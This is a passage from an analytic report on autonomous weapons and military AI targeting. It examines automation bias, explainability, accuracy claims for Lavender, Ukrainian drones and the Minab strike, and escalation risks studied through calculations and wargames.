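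These percentages are easy to misread. The 3.9% appears to be a share of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues look only at wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups, they estimate that cadets follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The 44.4% looks like widespread distrust of AI, but it probably includes many cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. (With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, one would expect about 524 trials. The study counts 516, which leaves no room for having excluded the cadets who agreed with the advice.)

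Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested". Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Listening more to a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so the result also shows that a reassuring label can sway future officers.

Real operators might do worse than the cadets. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate. The cadets finished the survey in about 12 minutes, but an operator might spend months using software that is right 98% of the time and gradually stop checking it.

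Neither experiment gave participants reasons for the advice, so neither shows whether explanations would have helped. Finding out would take a large trial. Suppose operators accept 8% of wrong targets without explanations and 4% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, experimenters would need about 550 wrong targets in each condition. If the software errs once in 50 targets, they would need about 27,500 targets in each condition. Experimenters could plant extra errors to save time, but the operators would then learn to be more suspicious than they would be in war.

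### Understanding or predictability

Some critics think nobody should use a weapon whose workings people cannot explain. Colijn and Podar write that "it is impossible to control or measure what we do not understand". They criticise the draft rules in Geneva for relying too much on testing, because a learned system can fail in conditions that nobody tested.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* adds that opaque software makes it hard for operators to judge a proposed attack. It also distinguishes two kinds of trust, one based on predictable performance and the other on confidence that the system will act in line with ethical values. Soldiers who know a comrade's values have some idea of what the comrade will do in an unforeseen situation. The paper argues that a weapon should earn both kinds, but acknowledges that the second is much harder to develop in a machine.

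On the opposing view, tested predictability matters more. Colijn and Podar's sentence is too strong, because people often measure things they do not understand. An army can hide explosives in some of 1,000 bags and count how many a sniffer dog finds, without knowing how the dog recognises the smell. A rule that required explanations might also favour a crude drone that is easy to explain but kills more civilians.

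Much of this disagreement depends on whether the weapon will be used in conditions like those of its tests. If so, the measured error rate is a good guide and the explanation adds little, but a faithful explanation helps people guess what will happen when conditions may change. Testers who know that the tank hunter relies on mud can expect trouble in the dry season, even if it made no mistakes in 3,000 trials in spring.

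However, such explanations usually cover one output at a time, so testers could look at 10,000 sensible heat maps and still miss the rare netting that makes the system mistake a bus for a tank. Druce and colleagues, after years of work on explainability for DARPA, write that it is impossible to directly understand how any reasonably complex agent of this kind gets from observations to actions. A rule that demanded complete understanding would therefore effectively ban most learned weapons for the foreseeable future, which some critics would welcome.

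A prediction test seems the better release criterion because it covers the part of DARPA's definition that matters most to a commander, knowing how the weapon will behave. Explanations would still be worth having if they improved operators' predictions or helped testers find faults. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) similarly advises developers to consider early what operators will need explained, and recommends that the Pentagon turn its principles for responsible AI into criteria that testers can measure.

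### Before launch, during an attack and afterwards

Explanations are probably most useful before launch, when people have time to study them. Two of DARPA's teams designed interfaces for this stage. Oregon State University's is for people who decide whether to accept a system into service, and the Palo Alto Research Center's lets users examine a simulated drone's abilities and predict how it will perform on a mission. A commander who knows that a drone confuses trucks with tanks when it views them from behind can choose a different approach route or weapon. This is more useful than knowing why the drone attacked one particular truck in a trial, which a commander rarely needs to know.

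In the seconds before a strike, an explanation can help only if someone is watching and can still stop the attack, which is impossible if the drone has lost its radio link. Even with a working link, a supervisor may have no more time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had about a minute. That is too short to study a heat map, but long enough to read a warning that the heat sensor and the camera are giving conflicting readings, or that the drone has never been tested in snow. These warnings would have to be rare, because a supervisor who has dismissed 50 of them will probably dismiss the next one. Hoffman and colleagues note that trust in a machine can collapse quickly when it raises many false alarms.

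After a strike, investigators have time to experiment. They can paint over parts of the recorded picture and rerun the same software to learn which feature made it classify a bus as a tank. They can then search for other buses with that feature and warn their owners or ground the drones. Another DARPA team, at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a way to identify which training examples most influenced a system's behaviour. If those examples are buses that somebody labelled as tanks, the developer can correct the mistake and investigators can ask that person about it.

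All of this requires the exact version of the software and the picture it processed. An army can keep a copy of every version at its base. The picture is harder to save, because the drone usually destroys itself in the attack and cannot send the picture back first if the enemy is jamming its radio.

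## Accuracy figures from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Almost none of the accuracy figures from recent wars describe an autonomous weapon. Most describe software that recommends targets to people, or drones that steer themselves to a target a person has marked. The figures are still worth examining because autonomous weapons would rely on similar software and no army has published better combat data.

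### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article in the magazine +972, described an Israeli program that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The article relies on unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, which it could not verify, the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. The data behind the program included some civil defence workers, so it may have learned to treat the habits of rescue crews as signs of militancy.

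The officers said Lavender was 90% accurate. According to Ynetnews, the intelligence unit reached this figure by checking a random sample of the program's results, and the army then approved using Lavender extensively. Abraham says the sample included several hundred people.

If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. If that 10% came from a sample of 300, its standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% range would be roughly 6.6% to 13.4%, or between 2,400 and 5,000 people listed by mistake. This is not an estimate of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list, and its strikes also killed people who were not on it.

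Sampling error is probably the smaller problem. The checkers had to decide who was a militant, presumably from intelligence much like the program's own, so they could have repeated its mistakes. The error rate also depends on the cut-off score. Suppose officers sample a list of the 12,000 highest scorers and find 5% of the names wrong, then lower the cut-off to add 25,000 people, of whom 15% are wrong. The longer list has 4,350 wrong names, but applying the original 5% to it would give only 1,850.

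Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender, so the 90% accuracy figure cannot show whether the program made targeting more or less accurate. Even a less accurate human process might have put fewer civilians at risk. If analysts had listed only 2,000 people in the same time and been wrong about 15% of them, they would have listed 300 by mistake.

One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target from Lavender's list before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Such a check could catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male civil defence worker. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person authorised each attack, but checking only the target's sex adds very little protection.

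The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

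Both accounts could be partly true, since officers can skip a check that the rules require. Review logs would help settle this by showing how many names analysts rejected. If they rejected about a tenth, they may have caught most of the errors, but if they rejected almost none, they can't have. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

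The AI Now Institute, an American research group, complains that no evaluations of Lavender are public. It sees the general lack of evidence as a strong reason for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous research provides enough assurance. Such a moratorium would be far broader than a pause on autonomous weapons, which would leave Lavender in use.

### Drone hit rates in Ukraine

The Ukrainian figures mostly concern last-mile drones. Trench Art dates their large-scale use to 2025 for small quadcopters and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

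CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) says automatic guidance raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so an attack can take one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The study is based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with the TFL-1 module, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. According to RBC-Ukraine, the module guides the drone over its final 400 to 500 metres.

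UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives less flattering numbers for the same module. All ten trial launches hit, but a brigade that later bought 100 modules reported a success rate of about 50% in its first 20 combat uses. Ten hits in 20 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%, but the trials were almost certainly easier than combat. If the module worked equally well in both, there would be less than a 1% chance of all ten misses happening in combat.

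Guidance probably helps a lot, because jamming would otherwise stop many drones, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Manufacturers supplied some of the figures, and the first units to get a new module may also have the best pilots. A pilot who correctly identifies a truck and then loses the video feed counts as a failure, so the low success rate without guidance doesn't measure human judgement.

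A hit rate measures how often a drone reaches whatever its operator marked, so it is not a safety rate. If operators mark a civilian vehicle by mistake in 3% of launches, and the drone is equally likely to hit civilian and military vehicles, then 3% of its hits will be on civilian vehicles, whatever its hit rate.

| | 1,000 launches, 20% hit rate | 1,000 launches, 80% hit rate | 250 launches, 80% hit rate |
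|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles hit | 194 | 776 | 194 |
| Civilian vehicles hit | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Drones that miss | 800 | 200 | 50 |

With the same number of launches, better guidance quadruples the number of civilian vehicles hit. If commanders instead launch only enough drones to destroy the same number of enemy vehicles, the number of civilian vehicles hit stays the same and far fewer stray drones explode elsewhere, which could save lives over a village. Nobody can tell from the hit rate alone which of these happened. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect such drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point, so some successful strikes may still damage neighbouring houses.

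There is less evidence about software that picks targets itself. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This figure reflects how many targets the software misses, but doesn't measure how often it attacks something else by mistake, such as a tractor instead of a tank.

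Ukraine may be able to collect better data. DroneXL (2026) reports that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, considers the country's new verified strike records the first real battlefield data it can base decisions on. The scheme that produces these records gives units credit for strikes, with more for longer-range ones. Calculating a safety rate would also require records of attacks on the wrong vehicle, which units have little reason to report if they earn credit only for successes.

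### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, had identified 157 of the dead by name after months of work, including 123 children. Airwars put the total at between 157 and 168.

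The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence against it is strong. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN, reports that within a week the military's own initial reviews pointed to an American strike. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible and that the strike was a war crime. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the strike would count as a hit under the measure used for Ukrainian drones.

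The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, which fenced it off more than a decade before the war. An official told Associated Press that an American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, says the analyst recorded the changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

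Cohen's sources say that databases also flagged intelligence on potential Iranian targets more generally as badly out of date, and that senior officers bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it. The mission considered this recklessness rather than mere negligence.

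No published evidence shows that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which are not autonomous because they fly to a location that people have chosen. It remains unclear whether AI advice contributed to the mistake. The software involved was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines satellite images and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes.

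Early reports mostly cleared AI of blame for the Iran school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and others who blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. But by September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation were telling Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg's sources also said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*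 (2026).

These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, software may have passed it on as a recommendation, and staff may have assumed that the software had checked it. But the claims about AI come from unnamed officials describing an investigation that the Pentagon had not published by late October, so a contribution from AI is plausible but unproven. To establish one, investigators would need Maven's logs to see what it recommended and which warnings it displayed, and would need to judge whether staff working without Maven would have checked the site.

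Better software might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that even an internet search could have revealed the school. Targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against public maps, according to Bloomberg, and Palantir built tools after the attack to look for inconsistencies in target records. Testers could measure how well such tools work by planting 50 outdated records among 1,000 and comparing how many of them staff catch with and without the tools.

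American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, so one known mistake, the Minab strike, would be less than 0.1% of them. That is a minimum, not an error rate for the campaign, because nobody has publicly investigated all the other strikes. The UN mission also attributed a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd that day to the United States, which denies it. A pause on autonomous weapons would not have prevented either strike, because it would not cover Maven or the missiles.

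### How often soldiers misidentify targets

Arkin's condition for ending a pause is that machines make fewer errors than soldiers. Checking this requires an error rate for soldiers. The closest thing to one comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military in Afghanistan. According to Lewis, about half of the civilian casualties from American operations there resulted from soldiers mistaking civilians for fighters. In most of the other cases, soldiers attacked the target they intended but also harmed civilians nearby.

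This share of the harm suggests where better software could help, but it is not an error rate. If soldiers misidentified civilians in 100 attacks, their error rate would be 1% out of 10,000 attacks but 0.1% out of 100,000. Software that is better at recognising fighters would do little to protect the bystanders in the other half of Lewis's cases, unless it could also detect people behind walls.

Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, Air Force Times reports. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The field moves fast, so current software may do much better. The figures also measure the identification of objects in images, not the accuracy of attacks. Since Maven advises people, the accuracy of analysts who use it would be more relevant. If they catch its mistakes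 and it helps them catch their own, they could do better than 84%, but automation bias could also make them do worse.

Recorded rates of human error in combat are probably too low, because armies fail to find many of the civilians they harm. Lewis found that video from aircraft often missed civilian casualties that investigators on the ground later confirmed. A camera overhead cannot see people under a collapsed roof, and survivors may have no safe way to report a death. In August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. Commanders at first described the strike as a successful attack on a would-be bomber, and it might still be recorded that way if reporters had not been on the scene.

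The first death count was low even after an attack as conspicuous as Minab. By the end of the day, doctors at the local hospital estimated that there were at least 108 bodies, about two-thirds of the eventual total, and warned that there were probably more. Iran had shut down the internet, and most foreign reporters could not enter the country. Associated Press reports that the Pentagon had sharply cut its civilian protection office, which stopped its work updating lists of sites that forces must not strike.

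Undercounting matters more because it probably affects soldiers and machines unequally. Suppose soldiers make 30 false engagements in 1,000 attacks and investigators find 10 of them, while a drone that transmits video of everything makes 20 in as many attacks and investigators find 18. The drone is safer but appears almost twice as dangerous. If the drone instead destroys its own records and investigators find only two of its false engagements, it appears five times safer than the soldiers, though it actually makes two-thirds as many.

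### What a fair comparison would need

For a fair comparison of error rates, soldiers and machines would have to do the same missions. Armies will naturally use a new weapon first where mistakes are least likely, which can make it look safer than it is. In this invented example, the machine has a higher error rate than soldiers both in open country and in towns, but a lower error rate overall.

| False engagements | Open country | Towns | All attacks |
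|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1 of 100 (1%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) |
| Machine | 18 of 900 (2%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

On a test range, experimenters can avoid this by assigning missions to soldiers or machines at random. In a war, they could run the targeting software on video from piloted drones, without letting it control anything, and record what it would have attacked. This would compare the pilot and the software on the same scenes. They could do this during a pause, and Ukraine must already have an enormous amount of suitable video. However, the video shows only what the pilot chose to look at, whereas a drone flying by itself would take its own route and might view the target from a worse angle.

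For an autonomous weapon, one side of the comparison should be the weapon alone, in the conditions in which commanders would release it. For Lavender or Maven, the comparison should be between a team of analysts with the software and a similar team without it. Both teams should have the time they would have in war, because a program that does well when officers spend 20 minutes on each target may do badly when they spend 20 seconds.

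The records should include every encounter, not only the attacks. Misses matter because a drone that aims at a bus and misses has made the same identification error as one that hits it. Near misses, such as an attack on a civilian that someone calls off at the last moment, are useful because they are more common than deaths. If near misses were ten times as common as false engagements, an experimenter could distinguish near-miss rates of 30% and 20% with about 290 attacks in each group, instead of the 3,800 needed to distinguish false-engagement rates of 3% and 2%. Researchers would first have to check that near misses predict actual false engagements, since a cautious crew might report more near misses but kill fewer people.

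Finally, someone other than the attacker has to decide which attacks were wrong. The Minab inquiry shows why, because although its investigating officer came from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, Central Command received the findings in April and still held them months later. To compare human and machine targeting, investigators should apply one definition of a lawful target, fixed in advance, and should not know whether a soldier or a machine chose each target. They would also need access to the sites, or at least to witnesses and unedited video.

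In a large war, investigators could not examine every strike as thoroughly as Airwars examined Minab, but they could examine a random sample. This would take far less work and, unlike a list of complaints, would include attacks that nobody had reported. If they examined 300 of an army's 10,000 strikes and found 9 false engagements, they could estimate that there were about 300 false engagements in total, with a 95% range of roughly 140 to 560.

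## Wargames with human players and the risk from interacting machines

Whether autonomous weapons make war between states more likely depends on how one army's machines interact with another's and on how leaders react. An audit of strikes could show how often a weapon attacks the wrong target, but it couldn't measure this risk. Hostile states have little experience of facing each other in a crisis with large fleets of autonomous weapons, so researchers rely mostly on arguments, calculations and wargames, in which people play out an imaginary conflict.

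### How autonomous weapons could make war more likely

The most common worry is speed. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, warns of an arms race in which each country gives people a smaller role in decisions because it fears its rival will act faster. Machines could then fight a battle before any commander understood why it started.

A simple calculation shows why tests of one side's weapons would not reveal this danger. Suppose two states' armed drones patrol a border and return fire. Each shot by side A draws an average of 1.5 shots from side B, and each shot by B draws 0.6 from A. One shot by A therefore leads to 0.9 further shots by A (1.5 × 0.6). Because this is below 1, the shooting dies out, after an average of 25 shots in all if A fires once to start it. Now suppose a software update raises A's reply rate from 0.6 to 0.8. A's testers would still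 see a restrained drone that fires fewer shots than it receives, but each shot by A now leads to 1.2 more, so each round is 20% larger than the last. After 20 rounds, which take a little over three minutes at ten seconds each, A is firing about 38 shots for every one it fired at the start.

Weapons can also cause trouble by doing exactly what leaders told them to. Scharre recounts that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When the Soviets shot one down, the Americans changed their minds. An autonomous weapon programmed with the earlier decision would have attacked.

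Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, share Heyns's worry that governments will start wars more readily if machines replace their soldiers. Strong rivals could have more small clashes, any of which might escalate. Weaker countries that cannot kill an invader's soldiers might turn to terrorism. Better software would not reduce these risks, because more capable weapons make it easier to leave soldiers at home.

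The same paper predicts that the weapons will spread worldwide and reports at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries. If armed groups obtain them, a state may be unable to tell who sent a drone that had no radio link to trace, and could retaliate against the wrong neighbour.

Rivalry may also push armies to use weapons before testing them properly. Scharre points out that a self-driving car company can collect millions of miles of data on ordinary roads, but armies have very little data from wars and cannot stage a real war for practice. An army that fears falling behind has a reason to skip even the tests it could do.

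### A thousand drones with the same fault

Large fleets create a further risk because every drone may run the same software. Suppose 1,000 drones guard a border, and each night every drone has a 1% chance of mistaking signal flares for an attack and opening fire. If the faults are independent, about ten drones will fire each night. If the faults all come from one flaw triggered by a rare condition, such as a certain kind of haze, the average is still ten a night, but all 1,000 drones fire on about one night in 100 and none fire on the other nights.

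| | Independent faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that fire | 10 | 10 |
| Most likely result | Between 4 and 16 fire | None fire |
| Chance that none fire | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that all fire | Practically zero | 1% |

A government could probably explain ten stray shots to its neighbour, but a thousand drones opening fire together would look like the start of a war. The chance of the drones firing together at least once over 100 such nights is 63%.

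A tester who tried one drone on 1,000 nights would expect about ten failures whether the fleet's faults were independent or shared a cause. To distinguish these cases, the tester can simply fly two drones through the same conditions and see whether they fail together. When one drone fails, the chance that the other does too is 1% if the faults are independent and 100% if they share a cause. Real fleets will usually fall somewhere in between.

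An army could also install a different program in half the fleet. If the two programs fail independently, the chance that all 1,000 drones fire falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But the chance that at least 500 fire roughly doubles, to 1 in 50, because either program can fail. Independence is also hard to achieve, since two developers may train their software on the same images.

### The flash crash

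People who fear a war between machines often compare it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the American stock market lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Scharre attributes the crash to brittle algorithms, high-speed trading, an unstable market and people who exploited the algorithms' predictable behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same parallel and warns that even weapon systems that pass their tests individually could cause a catastrophe when armies deploy them together.

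To limit such crashes rather than prevent every one, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. On one day in 2015, markets around the world triggered more than 1,200 of them. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that armies adopt something similar. The border drones, for example, could stop firing after three return shots until an officer approved more.

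The comparison fails here because a stock exchange can halt all traders at once, and in war, as Scharre notes, no referee can call a time-out. If only one side's drones stop after three shots, the enemy has a reason to keep firing. Jamming may cut the drones off from the officer, so the designers must decide in advance whether the drones then stop or continue. A missile strike also cannot be undone, whereas exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades of 2010.

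In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs act in microseconds and can keep trading all day. Drones take minutes to reach a target and eventually run out of ammunition, which leaves people some time to intervene. A runaway exchange seems more likely in missile defence, where seconds matter, or in cyberspace, where Scharre thinks the risk is especially serious.

### RAND's war over the Senkaku Islands

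*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, published in 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation, describes a wargame about such risks. In the game's scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems, and players chose how much autonomy to give their systems.

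The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes the game. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI that supported its decisions, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. The United States and Japan then held large exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China only watched.

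China's AI next ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died so far, but the allies decided to tolerate no more and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which retreated with damage and casualties. The game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

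Wong recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". The researchers had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but there is little evidence of this in the moves that the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes. The Americans misunderstood the blockade, China apparently thought it could attack uncrewed machines at little risk, and the allies had time to decide that China's behaviour was unacceptable before they sank the submarine. Misread signals and a willingness to attack machines seem to have mattered at least as much as speed.

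Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, but a rival may be unable to see a software setting. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

RAND's most useful idea is probably to ask whether people or machines make the decisions, and which of them are exposed to attack. Escalation is less likely when people decide and machines are exposed, as was mostly the case for the United States and Japan, than when machines decide and people are exposed, as on the Chinese side. But the safer arrangement also left the allies reacting to China's moves, so an army may be tempted to adopt the more dangerous one in order to win.

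### Losing a drone and losing a crew

RAND did not run the same crisis without autonomous systems for comparison. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran games that differed only in whether the aircraft shot down had a crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to advise a senior American commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia has shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board were dead.

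| Teams that… | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed plane lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| recommended a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| feared that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, threats and shows of force. Some players joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost a crew chose strikes, but most still worried about starting a larger war. One team picked targets that looked empty, such as hangars, to limit casualties.

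Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. They also preferred milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

Real events fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

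However, these experiments tested how people respond to losing a remotely piloted drone, not an autonomous weapon. They do not show how a government would respond if a rival's machine killed its soldiers by mistake, which is the more worrying case. The games also had no opponent to respond to the team's plan, so the crisis could not develop through a series of moves as it did in RAND's game.

In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down drones when they expect little retaliation. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, his later book argues that drones also make leaders more willing to start confrontations, so conflicts become more frequent but generally less intense.

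Whether drones make war more or less likely depends on how often confrontations occur and how likely each one is to grow into a war. Suppose a confrontation between crewed aircraft has a 5% chance of becoming a war and one between drones has a 1% chance. Drones would then raise the risk of war only if they made confrontations more than five times as common. Lin-Greenberg's games provide evidence on the chance of escalation, but neither they nor RAND's game measured how often confrontations occur. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation at RAND's graduate school, offers some evidence on the willingness to start wars. It found that robotic technology had no significant effect on the Russian public's support for a military intervention in the scenario it tested. However, public support is only one influence on leaders, and perhaps a weak one in Russia.

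### What so few games can show

A single game can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of. Wong quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that people, however intelligent, can't list things that haven't occurred to them. Before the game, few analysts would have listed a one-ship blockade that the other side found meaningless.

A single game can't show how likely such a danger is. Even if only one game in 20 would escalate, a researcher who ran a single game could get that one. The result also depends on who played. Neither China nor the United States had deployed such systems on a large scale in 2020, so people had to imagine what "China's AI" would do. If they had imagined a more cautious machine, the war might not have started.

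Lin-Greenberg's seven games are stronger evidence because they had a control group. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes, and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft lost made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly those three is 1 in 35. So the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The results are consistent with a strike recommendation rate as low as 37% among teams that lost a crew and as high as 53% among teams that did not. Lin-Greenberg considers the sample too small for statistical inference and relies partly on what the players said.

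Running more games would not remove the biases in how people play them. Nobody dies if a player makes a mistake, so players may take more risks than they would in reality. They also expect something to happen in a game, so they may act when real leaders would wait. These biases matter less when researchers compare two versions of a game, because they probably affect both. But they make the rate of escalation in any one version a poor forecast of how often real crises would escalate.

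Many wargames with autonomous systems do not cover escalation. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to see how well remotely operated and autonomous vehicles would fight. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) explored how underwater drones could help the United States around Taiwan and found them useful but not decisive. Such games can help a military choose what to buy, but a weapon that performs well in them could still make a crisis more dangerous.

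### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Sceptics think many of these scenarios assume that armies act foolishly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which deals mainly with nuclear weapons, sets out their argument. Armies want their weapons to work, so they test them and hesitate to use those they cannot validate. Leaders also want to control whether a conflict escalates, which gives them a strong reason not to hand that decision to a machine. Uncertainty about AI might even make them more cautious.

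RAND researchers Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak examined six ways AI might lead to war. They summarised their view in the title of their article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

History partly supports the sceptics. Deadly mistakes seldom start wars, because leaders usually have time to decide that they do not want one. The United States and Iran did not go to full-scale war in 1988, even after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. An accident with autonomous weapons would be more likely to start a war only if it left leaders less time to decide or looked more deliberate, as a thousand drones firing together would.

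The weak point is the assumption that armies act on what they learn from tests. The US Army did not act on its tests of the Patriot missile system before 2003. Armies also make decisions under pressure, so a general who would never automate return fire in peacetime might do so after losing a base to a faster enemy.

The nuclear paper offers a way to reconcile the two views. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, so the danger changes with time. If this also holds for autonomous weapons, the early years are the riskiest. A pause would help only if armies could learn when to distrust the weapons without using them in combat.

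### Research that could measure the risk

Setting a threshold for systemic risk requires better evidence than either side has. RAND recommends that armies evaluate how likely new weapons and new ways of using them are to escalate a conflict, and that researchers run wargames with more scenarios.

One approach is to repeat the same game many times while changing only one thing. League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most of the wargames they reviewed that were presented as analytic had too few runs and inadequate controls. Their plan relies mainly on AI players, including language models, which can play hundreds of games in hours but may not behave like officers. With human players, researchers could give half the teams weapons that need an officer's approval for each shot and the other half weapons that do not, then compare how often each group starts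 a battle that kills people. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a similar design in 2023, with randomised crisis games that varied what players knew about a rival's AI.

Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in escalation from 20% to 40% of games, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind. At four players per game, that is 640 people, compared with Lin-Greenberg's 28. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, they would need about 2,300 games of each kind, which is hardly feasible with officers. Lin-Greenberg also suggests recruiting civilian officials and players from other countries, since American officers may not react as a Chinese or Russian cabinet would.

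Another kind of study would link the software of opposing weapons in a simulator. For the border drones, researchers would measure how many further shots each shot triggers, whether the firing stops without intervention, and how long officers have to stop it. They could also run many copies of the same program under the same conditions to look for shared faults. Simulations could cover thousands of encounters, including rare ones that a wargame with human players would probably miss.

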